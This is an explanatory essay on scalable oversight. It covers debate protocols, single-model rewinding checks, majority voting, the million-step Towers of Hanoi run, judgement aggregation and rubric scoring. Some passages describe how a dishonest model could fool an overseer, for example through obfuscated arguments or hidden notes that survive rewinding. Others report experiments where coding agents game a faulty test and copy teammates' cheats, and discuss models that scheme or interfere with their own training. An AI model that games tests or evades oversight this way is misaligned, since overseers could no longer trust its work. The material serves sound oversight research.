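Separate contexts are now common in commercial products, mainly because they let a system read more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts sub-agents, which search the web in parallel, each in its own context. The sub-agents return condensed findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to search further or write the report. Another agent then adds the citations.

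On Anthropic's internal test, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which sub-agents can easily divide. This result is consistent with Tran and Kiela, because the budgets were not equal. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says the design suits tasks with many independent parts and works less well for most coding, where the parts depend on one another.

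These products isolate contexts mostly to keep clutter away from the lead agent, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues did so to hide the original question from the calls that answered its parts. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an agent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the lead agent needs.

The sub-agents need to know a lot about the task. When Anthropic's lead agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers told the lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear limits. Detailed instructions prevent this confusion, but they could also pass on the lead agent's assumptions or a user's mistaken suggestion, both of which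 factored decomposition tries to keep out.

Anthropic found faults in much the same way as Ought had. Users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded full traces. People who tried the system themselves also found that the early agents consistently chose websites written to rank well in search engines over more reliable sources such as academic papers. If a lead agent received several reports based on such sites, the reports could have agreed perfectly with each other.

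## Debate: checking one branch instead of combining all

A lead agent that receives twenty reports has to combine them into one answer, and nobody may notice if it does this badly. Debate avoids most of that work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. For a hard question, the models can argue their way down a question tree to a single leaf, and the person judges only that leaf.

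### One path through the tree

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large change to a company's software. An expert would need far too long to read it all, so a second model acts as the opponent. The first model states sub-claims that would settle the matter if they were all true, and the opponent attacks the one it thinks is weakest. The first model defends that sub-claim with narrower ones, and so on until they reach something a person can judge. With some invented details, a small tree might look like this:

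| Sub-claim | Leaf claims that support it |
|---|---|
| Refunds come out right | The tax rate is current; partial refunds work; the currency library rounds to the nearest penny |
| Customer data stays private | The log omits card numbers; only staff can open the records; the system encrypts its backups |
| The site stays fast | Each page makes one database call; images load last; the system archives old orders |

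The opponent attacks the claim about refunds, then the one about the library. The first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs an older version, which rounds down. The person looks up the version number and settles the debate without reading the code.

The person judges one leaf out of nine. With three sub-claims under every claim and ten levels, the tree would have 59,049 leaves, and the person would still judge only one, after the opponent had made ten choices.

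One false leaf defeats the answer, as under the family's strictest rule for the flat, but nobody collects the other eight answers. The person trusts them because the opponent could have attacked any of them and didn't. That is reasonable only if the opponent is trying to win, knows where the weak claim is and can show the person what is wrong with it. If only one leaf were false, an opponent that chose branches at random would find it one time in nine in the small tree and one time in 59,049 in the large one.

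Sub-claims can also all be true without supporting the claim above them, as happened with the Chinese film in Ought's experiment. Barnes and Christiano ran into this trick in 2020 when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, as they describe in *Debate update*. They addressed it by letting the opponent attack the inference itself, by asking which answer to the main question is better given the answers to the sub-questions.

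They also replaced wins with a score that penalizes confident mistakes, because if a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% in 98 debates out of 100. To stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement, the researchers proposed saving a copy of the model whenever it makes such a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which branch the debate has followed since.

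### Human judgement as an oracle

To prove that debate finds the right answer, you first have to define the right answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a task as a computation that sometimes asks a person for a judgement. In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings the computation cannot see, and here the oracle is human judgement. If M is the set of instructions, O the oracle and x the question, then the correct answer is

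Mᴼ(x),

which is whatever you would get by carrying out the instructions in full and asking a person every time they call for a judgement.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for the oracle. Model A carries out all the instructions and writes down each step. When a step requires a judgement, it predicts how people would vote, for instance that three-quarters of them would call a certain study flawed.

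Model B checks each step and can stop the process at any step it thinks is wrong. If B objects to A's prediction that three-quarters of human raters would call the study flawed, raters judge the study, and A wins if the actual share is close enough. If B never objects, A's result stands. During training, people judge the disputed steps. Once the models are in use, nobody consults a person, and users trust A's answer unless B objects.

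Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whichever model is honest can win at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The honest model needs little more computation than the task itself, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

The number of human judgements needed grows with the task's sensitivity to those judgements. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point can shift the final probability by at most K points, the number needed grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require millions of ratings of the disputed step, so a practical version would need much smaller constants.

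The definition also determines what counts as a mistake. If most people overlook a subtle flaw in a caffeine study, the correct answer under this definition includes that study.

In a simpler version of the protocol, A states where its work stood at the halfway point, B says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A million steps take about 20 rounds. B can always choose the correct half because B can do the whole computation too. This version works only if somebody can write out the full argument in steps a person could check, which rules out many of the questions people wanted debate for.

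### Obfuscated arguments

In debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that the honest debater often did not know which half of the argument contained the mistake. They called an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can find the step that makes it false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one flaw, which could be anywhere. The conclusion is false, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This case is unusual because there is always exactly one error, so calculations that assume independent errors don't apply. A judge who examines 100 random steps has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. Reaching a 90% chance takes 900 steps, which saves almost no work compared with checking the whole argument.

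The judge cannot reject every long argument in which nobody can point to a flaw. When an honest debater gives a sound argument of 1,000 steps, a dishonest opponent can still say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. To the judge, this looks nearly the same as a debate in which the argument is flawed but the honest opponent cannot find the mistake, because the steps the judge checks look fine in both.

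Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater shows that the number has prime factors by applying a test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to identify the false claim at every level of the debate. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, a warning the judge did not have in the physics arguments.

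In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for it and repeats the process. Eventually the debater has plenty of false claims to build on, without needing to know which ones are false.

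Honest arguments were also long and fragile. One had around 30 claims with less than half of its tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any leaf was roughly 100% against 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Part of the difficulty is that experts often know things from having solved many similar problems, and an argument that a layperson can follow may look nothing like the expert's real reasons.

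Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search, or robust enough that only many flaws together would make its conclusion false. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument, and that iterated amplification might have the same limitation.

Later experiments have mostly tested something easier. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had language models judge debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. The judge read the whole debate instead of following one branch of a deep tree. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single model assigned to argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge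 could not, but it made little or no difference on most other tasks. Irving has since written that follow-up experiments on oversight were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so the lack of reports of such arguments since 2020 is not very reassuring.

### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, changes who has to point to an error. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. After the prover answers the question and the estimator gives a first probability, the debate goes like this:

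1. The prover lists sub-claims that would settle the question.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false among them.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two models repeat these steps on that sub-claim until they reach a leaf.
5. A person judges the leaf. If the prover said the probability was too low, it gains the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the probability. If it said too high, it gains the reverse.

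The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Similar rewards apply higher up the tree, where a program draws a set of sub-answers from the estimator's probabilities, combines them, and compares the result with the probability the estimator gave for the claim above. The estimator therefore loses points if it rates every sub-claim as certain but the whole claim as doubtful. The prover also gets a small reward when its original answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

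Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It gives each sub-claim 90%, and specifies that exactly one of them is false. That keeps its numbers consistent, whereas ten independent probabilities of 90% would make the main claim 35% likely. If the prover picks a sub-claim and says 90% is too low, its average gain is

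0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A prover whose ten sub-claims were all true would gain 0.1 every time. A judge could not tell these two arguments apart by looking at one leaf, but their scores would diverge over many debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this more generally. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover from gaining on average, even when neither can find the flaw in the argument. An honest prover can always earn a positive average score, but only if it knows the right answer to each sub-claim and the argument is stable.

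Stability means that small errors in the parts cannot add up to a large error in the whole. An argument has stability ρ if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. In the example, lowering the probability of each sub-claim from 100% to 90% took the main claim from certain to impossible, so ρ is 10.

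The paper's example of a more stable claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those positive results would have to be overturned to remove the majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. If the claim were instead that 100 studies are all correct, a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to make it false every time.

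Less stable arguments also give a weaker training signal. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level down the tree, so that the person's verdict at the leaf outweighs any earlier misjudgements by the estimator. For a tree with d levels, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹.

With three levels, that is 1/16 if ρ is 2, 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, compared with a stake of up to 1 at the leaf. Widening the tree also quickly raises the bound on the estimator's computation, which includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

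The method also rejects some true answers, because they have no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it should reject them when the steps depend on imprecise human judgements. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Rewinding a single model

Debate needs an honest model on one side, and an overseer may not have one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that might be lying, and relies on the overseer's ability to save the model's state and restore it later. It builds on *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which also removed the second model but left the overseer with more work.

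The model carries out the whole computation, filling in an answer wherever the instructions call for a human judgement. It stores the full record in an encoding that lets an overseer check its consistency by reading only a few bits. The overseer saves the model's state, asks for one bit, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Restoring the state removes any trace of earlier requests, so the model cannot adjust one false answer to fit another. Finally, the overseer compares a random sample of the answers the model filled in with the oracle's actual answers.

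This catches a wrong result only if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share ε of the human judgements would not change the outcome. The result can then be false only if more than that share of the filled-in answers are wrong. If ε is 1%, 300 random checks miss all the wrong answers less than 5% of the time. The argument with one flaw in 1,000 steps is not robust, because a single wrong judgement is enough to change its conclusion.

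Guan and colleagues prove that a lying model can fool the overseer at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has, and repetition lowers that chance. In their experiment, the oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The largest computation called it 67 million times, but the overseer needed only about 76 calls to bring the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. Such a small sample can be this reliable only if a wrong result requires about 30% of the answers to be wrong, and most arguments are much less robust than that. The overseer saved time only on computations with more than about seven million calls, but if a person were answering the calls, the number of calls would matter more than the computing time.

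The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the overseer does not rewind. This may be hard to rule out for agents with tools, as the messages between the Hugging Face attackers showed.

### A person who checks the claims

In the protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a model makes a claim to a fallible person. In each round, the person chooses something to check and the model supplies the details. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or the rounds run out.

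The guarantee depends on how often a check can pass when the claim is false and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Given limits on both rates, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, whatever the model outputs. But each extra check makes it more likely that a true claim will fail by accident.

For example, a conference organiser might check a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each check has a 5% chance of finding the problem. An organiser who never made mistakes would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, which is more work than checking all 20 requirements. If the organiser wrongly reported a violation in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule would pass all 59 only 55% of the time.

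The method works better when each check can reveal an error anywhere in the claim. For example, you can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so its chance of passing five is at most about 3%. With the same 1% rate of mistakes, a correct product passes all five 95% of the time. Few questions about policy or safety have a test like that, and anyone who uses the method has to show that their question does.

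In the experiments, a second language model took the person's place and checked a first model's answers to difficult exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. It also rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model had been told to defend. Because no people took part, the experiments do not show how often people make mistakes in such checks or how quickly they tire.

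### When the judge is wrong in a pattern

Occasional errors are easier to handle than errors most people share. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors in AI safety research, much of which has no clear criteria for success and involves questions on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people tend to be too optimistic about new safety schemes, asking more people would not help.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. He proposes letting the opponent overwrite the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that share. With 10,000 equally likely questions and an ε of 1%, the opponent could change 100 answers. The debater defending a claim then wins only if its argument holds under the worst possible choice of those 100. An argument in which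 every leaf must be true would fail if the opponent overwrote one leaf.

The rule depends on which questions you count. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer every debate towards that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they can't see how often people get those questions wrong. Irving's proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and he is unsure how much of the proof would hold for real debaters.

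In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. He also pointed out that the judgements relevant to one topic might be such a tiny share of all possible questions that the opponent could overwrite every one of them. Irving replied to the first point that larger teams of experts with more time could provide some evidence. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on how large an ε the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

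Earlier experiments may also have overstated how well human judges will do. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It found that the evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky says that superalignment, or aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

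Yudkowsky's and Irving's earlier writing is closer on the narrower question of whether sound steps make a trustworthy whole. Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that well-meaning parts do not guarantee a well-meaning system. In his 2025 post, Irving also treats checking the steps as insufficient to establish that the whole is safe. At best, debate gives the answer that the full computation would have given if people had made every judgement, and the safety of that answer is a separate assumption. Irving responds by looking for protocols that need weaker assumptions about people, ones that researchers could test by experiment.

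## Voting on every step

In debate, a person checks one disputed step and trusts the rest because nobody objected to it. Another way to catch mistakes is to ask every sub-question several times and take a vote on the answer. Christiano proposed a version of this in 2016, called reliability amplification, to stop errors from building up over the rounds of what became iterated amplification.

### Three answers instead of one

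Suppose three copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three copies are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If it starts at 1%, three votes bring it down to about 0.03%.

Most questions that need oversight have more than one acceptable answer, so copies of a model can all be right without agreeing. Christiano imagined a model that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can push the error rate below 1%. He therefore had the three copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and vote for every proposal they approved of. This helps only if good copies recognise good proposals more often than chance. The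 copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad copy could propose something with a flaw the others cannot see.

Long tasks are also difficult because three copies may start with three different plans, all of them sound. If the group follows one plan for a while and the copy that proposed it then fails, the other two can't take over unless all three worked out a shared plan beforehand.

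A commenter objected that voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right, the majority has only a 35% chance. Voting also doesn't help a model that averages 90% because it is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a later method that combines several different models. Its guarantees hold as long as an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. The guarantees also depend on how much the good models' answers overlap, so the problem of the 99 good answers arises here too.

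### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration of voting on every step. It had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, with 20 disks. The disks start on the first of three pegs, stacked by size with the smallest on top. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 moves with 20. The best reasoning models of mid-2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but failed every time with a few more.

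The team's system calls the model separately for each move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but none of the earlier reasoning, and returns the next move and the new position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it.

For every move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of any other. To see how well this works, suppose only two answers are possible, and each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. In the swapped sequence, the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped version has k more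 wrong votes than right ones, so the swapped version is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Every winning sequence has a partner like this, so

P(wrong answer wins) = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ × P(right answer wins).

One of the two answers has to win eventually, so the probabilities add up to 1 and

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect game is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time.

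| Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more calls and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. At this accuracy, each extra vote of lead makes wrong moves 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

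The calculation also explains why each call makes a single move. If a call made 1,000 moves at once, all of them would be right only 0.004% of the time, and the system would have to collect a huge number of answers before two correct ones matched. By the team's formula, solving the puzzle would then cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves and projected the cost of a full run with each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes of the commercial models, but the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success, saving thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was well under 1%, so a lead of three votes was enough. The full run took more than three million calls, and every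 move was correct.

### Why the puzzle suits voting

Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to follow it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they left for later work. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the experiment, also describes the system as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan". If the strategy had been wrong, voting would still have selected the moves that followed it throughout the million-move run.

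Each position also has exactly one right move under the strategy, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. A simple program can work out that move, which let the team measure the model's accuracy in advance and choose k. The team acknowledges that this program could have solved the puzzle alone, but the aim was to test long chains of model calls. Combining the answers takes almost no work, since the solution is just the list of moves in order.

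A city choosing between two transit designs has none of these advantages. Nobody can give the model a reliable procedure for weighing cost against fairness, and two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. Without known answers, nobody can tell whether p is 0.99 or 0.4.

In a smaller experiment, the team did let models decide how to split a problem. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication, and further calls voted on the splits, the answers to the parts and how to combine those answers. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. This is one of the few tests of voting on the combining step, though multiplication again has one right answer.

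### Testing for independence

The formula assumes that one wrong vote does not make another wrong vote on the same move more likely. An early check supported this. The team ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times.

If the model made independent mistakes at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one of the million moves in the full run. This happened much more often when the team accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept contradicting itself until it hit the length limit.

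The system therefore discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where two votes were both wrong.

Some errors remained. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some answers the model read one list backwards, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where the top disk was disk 2, and put disk 13 there. Luckily, these answers gave the resulting position in two different forms, so the system counted them as two rival answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together.

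More votes cannot fix a move that the model usually gets wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% of the time when it is ten. One such move would ruin the game, and a test on 10,000 random moves would have about a 1% chance of including it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using a mix of models, so that one odd input does not cause the same error in every vote.

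### Agents that see each other's answers

In the puzzle, no voter saw another's answer. Teams of AI agents usually share files and messages, which can create correlated errors where there were few before. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads. The agents got programming problems in which one visible test was faulty and failed every correct program. Their instructions were not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task.

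Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Suppose a system takes the majority answer of three such agents. If each independently cheats 7% of the time, the majority cheats 1.4% of the time. If all three have seen an accepted cheat and each cheats 94% of the time, the majority cheats 99% of the time, so voting makes a bad result more likely than using a single agent would.

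In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record still cheated. One likely reason is that agents can still see a program in the record that passes the faulty test, even if it is labelled rejected. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did if it had already been labelled accepted.

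Separate contexts reduced cheating. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show how far other kinds of mistake spread this way. But the results are a good reason to collect votes before voters can read each other's answers.

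### Overall safety assessments

Correlated errors are hardest to deal with when the answers are probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches whether the next generation is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. To be useful, the assessment has to be well calibrated, meaning that claims given a 99% probability should turn out true about 99% of the time.

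Invented numbers show how large the mistake can be when ten papers rest on the same theory. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before anyone read the papers, and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 4,096, a risk of about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are no evidence about scheming, the risk cannot fall below 10% of 20%. That is 2%, about 80 times higher, and adding another hundred papers based on the same theory would not lower it.

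The overlap arises because copies of an agent share their training, human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the overlap. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, they could make three claims: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two match. Knowing whether one claim is true doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing whether two are true settles the third.

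The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time. People might also discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after the company has released the model, whereas anyone can look up afterwards whether a move in a puzzle was wrong.

One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but the assessment then depends on who picks them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a few new experiments that capture the findings of a large body of research. They would score the experiments by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the new experiments alone. People could then examine the short list carefully. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events whose outcomes eventually become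 known.

Some of the sub-questions have no agreed answer. For instance, researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, and assessors would have to judge how much such an experiment reveals about a model not trained that way. If three out of five experts call the experiment relevant, the result of a majority vote is simply yes, with no indication of how close the vote was. Asking 500 experts would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't settle it.

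The prospects are better where benchmarks exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting can go wrong even when nobody reasons badly, as in the court's contract case. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a model's test results are good evidence that it is not scheming. They agree that the results are good evidence only if the tests were well designed and the model did not realise it was being tested.

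| | Were the tests well designed? | Was the model unaware of them? | Are the results good evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

As in the court, the majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared premises.

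In their workplace example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if convinced that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so every point passes by two votes to one even though all three employees oppose the plan. In a larger tree, if ten reviewers each doubt a different one of ten premises, every premise passes by nine votes to one even though nobody believes the conclusion.

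Five years before Dietrich and List's theorem, List and Pettit proved a similar one for methods that treat all voters alike and all propositions alike. Groups still reach decisions because they give up one of the conditions. They can let one person decide, give the premises priority over the conclusion, or accept only what a large majority supports. With k propositions, answers never contradict each other if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For the three reviewers that means more than two-thirds, so neither premise passes. For 100 sub-questions and a main question it means more than 99%, so a panel of 100 people would have to be unanimous on every answer.

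### Different people for different sub-questions

In Ought's experiments, as in most plans for large question trees, different people answer different sub-questions, so nobody votes on the conclusion. The premises therefore take priority by default, and the disagreement never becomes visible.

If a large pool of reviewers is split equally between people who think like A, like B and like C, and one randomly chosen reviewer answers each sub-question, both answers are yes 44% of the time. If a separate panel of 101 reviewers votes on each sub-question instead, both are yes more than 99.9% of the time. Extra votes make the tree's conclusion more certain, as they did with the puzzle, but here two-thirds of the pool would reject that conclusion.

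Voting on the premises can be reasonable because people may judge the parts better than the whole. Suppose a conclusion requires two premises to be true, and three reviewers each judge each premise correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the conclusion. If only one is true, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the conclusion 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore accepts more good evidence but also slightly more bad evidence. That trade may not be worth making when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

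It also matters who decides what counts as a premise. List and Pettit point out that people can reason from premises to a conclusion or from a conclusion back to the premises. If reviewer B is sure that the results are worthless, hearing the majority's view of the premises might lead B to reconsider whether the tests were well designed. In a question tree, answers are passed only upwards, so the people who judged the tests never learn what others concluded from their verdict. If the tree is small enough for one person to complete, asking a few reviewers to answer every sub-question and give their own conclusion would reveal the gap between the majority's view of the premises and its view of the conclusion.

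## Rubrics: adding up many small judgements

A vote combines several answers to the same question. A rubric combines answers to many different questions about one piece of work. Whoever writes the rubric replaces "Is this answer good?" with a list of criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right dose, and gives each one a weight. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and a weighted sum, like the one the family used for the flat, turns the marks into a score:

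score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Faults have negative weights, and a total below 0 counts as 0. The division puts every score between 0 and 1, so people can compare scores on questions with different lists of criteria.

### How a dangerous answer can win

Suppose a parent writes that their three-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. Here is a rubric with invented weights, applied to two answers:

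| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says to keep offering milk | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what causes fevers | 2 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 13/26 = 50% | 16/26 = 62% |

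Answer B is thorough and friendly, but it tells the parent to wait and see how the baby is in the morning. It wins because the points for five minor criteria add up to more than the points for the one that matters.

A veto criterion would fix this. If any answer that fails to send the parent for help scores 0, A wins by 50% to 0. A larger weight on the urgent advice can also work, but it would have to exceed 16, the total of all the other weights, to guarantee that an answer without the advice never beats one with it.

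But somebody has to think of a veto in advance. An answer that met all six criteria and also told the parent to give the baby aspirin, which is dangerous for children, would score 100% because no criterion mentions medicines. A holistic judge, who reads the whole answer and gives one score, might notice the aspirin. But the judge might also be swayed by B's thoroughness, and a single score would not show the judge's reasons.

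### PaperBench: a tree of requirements

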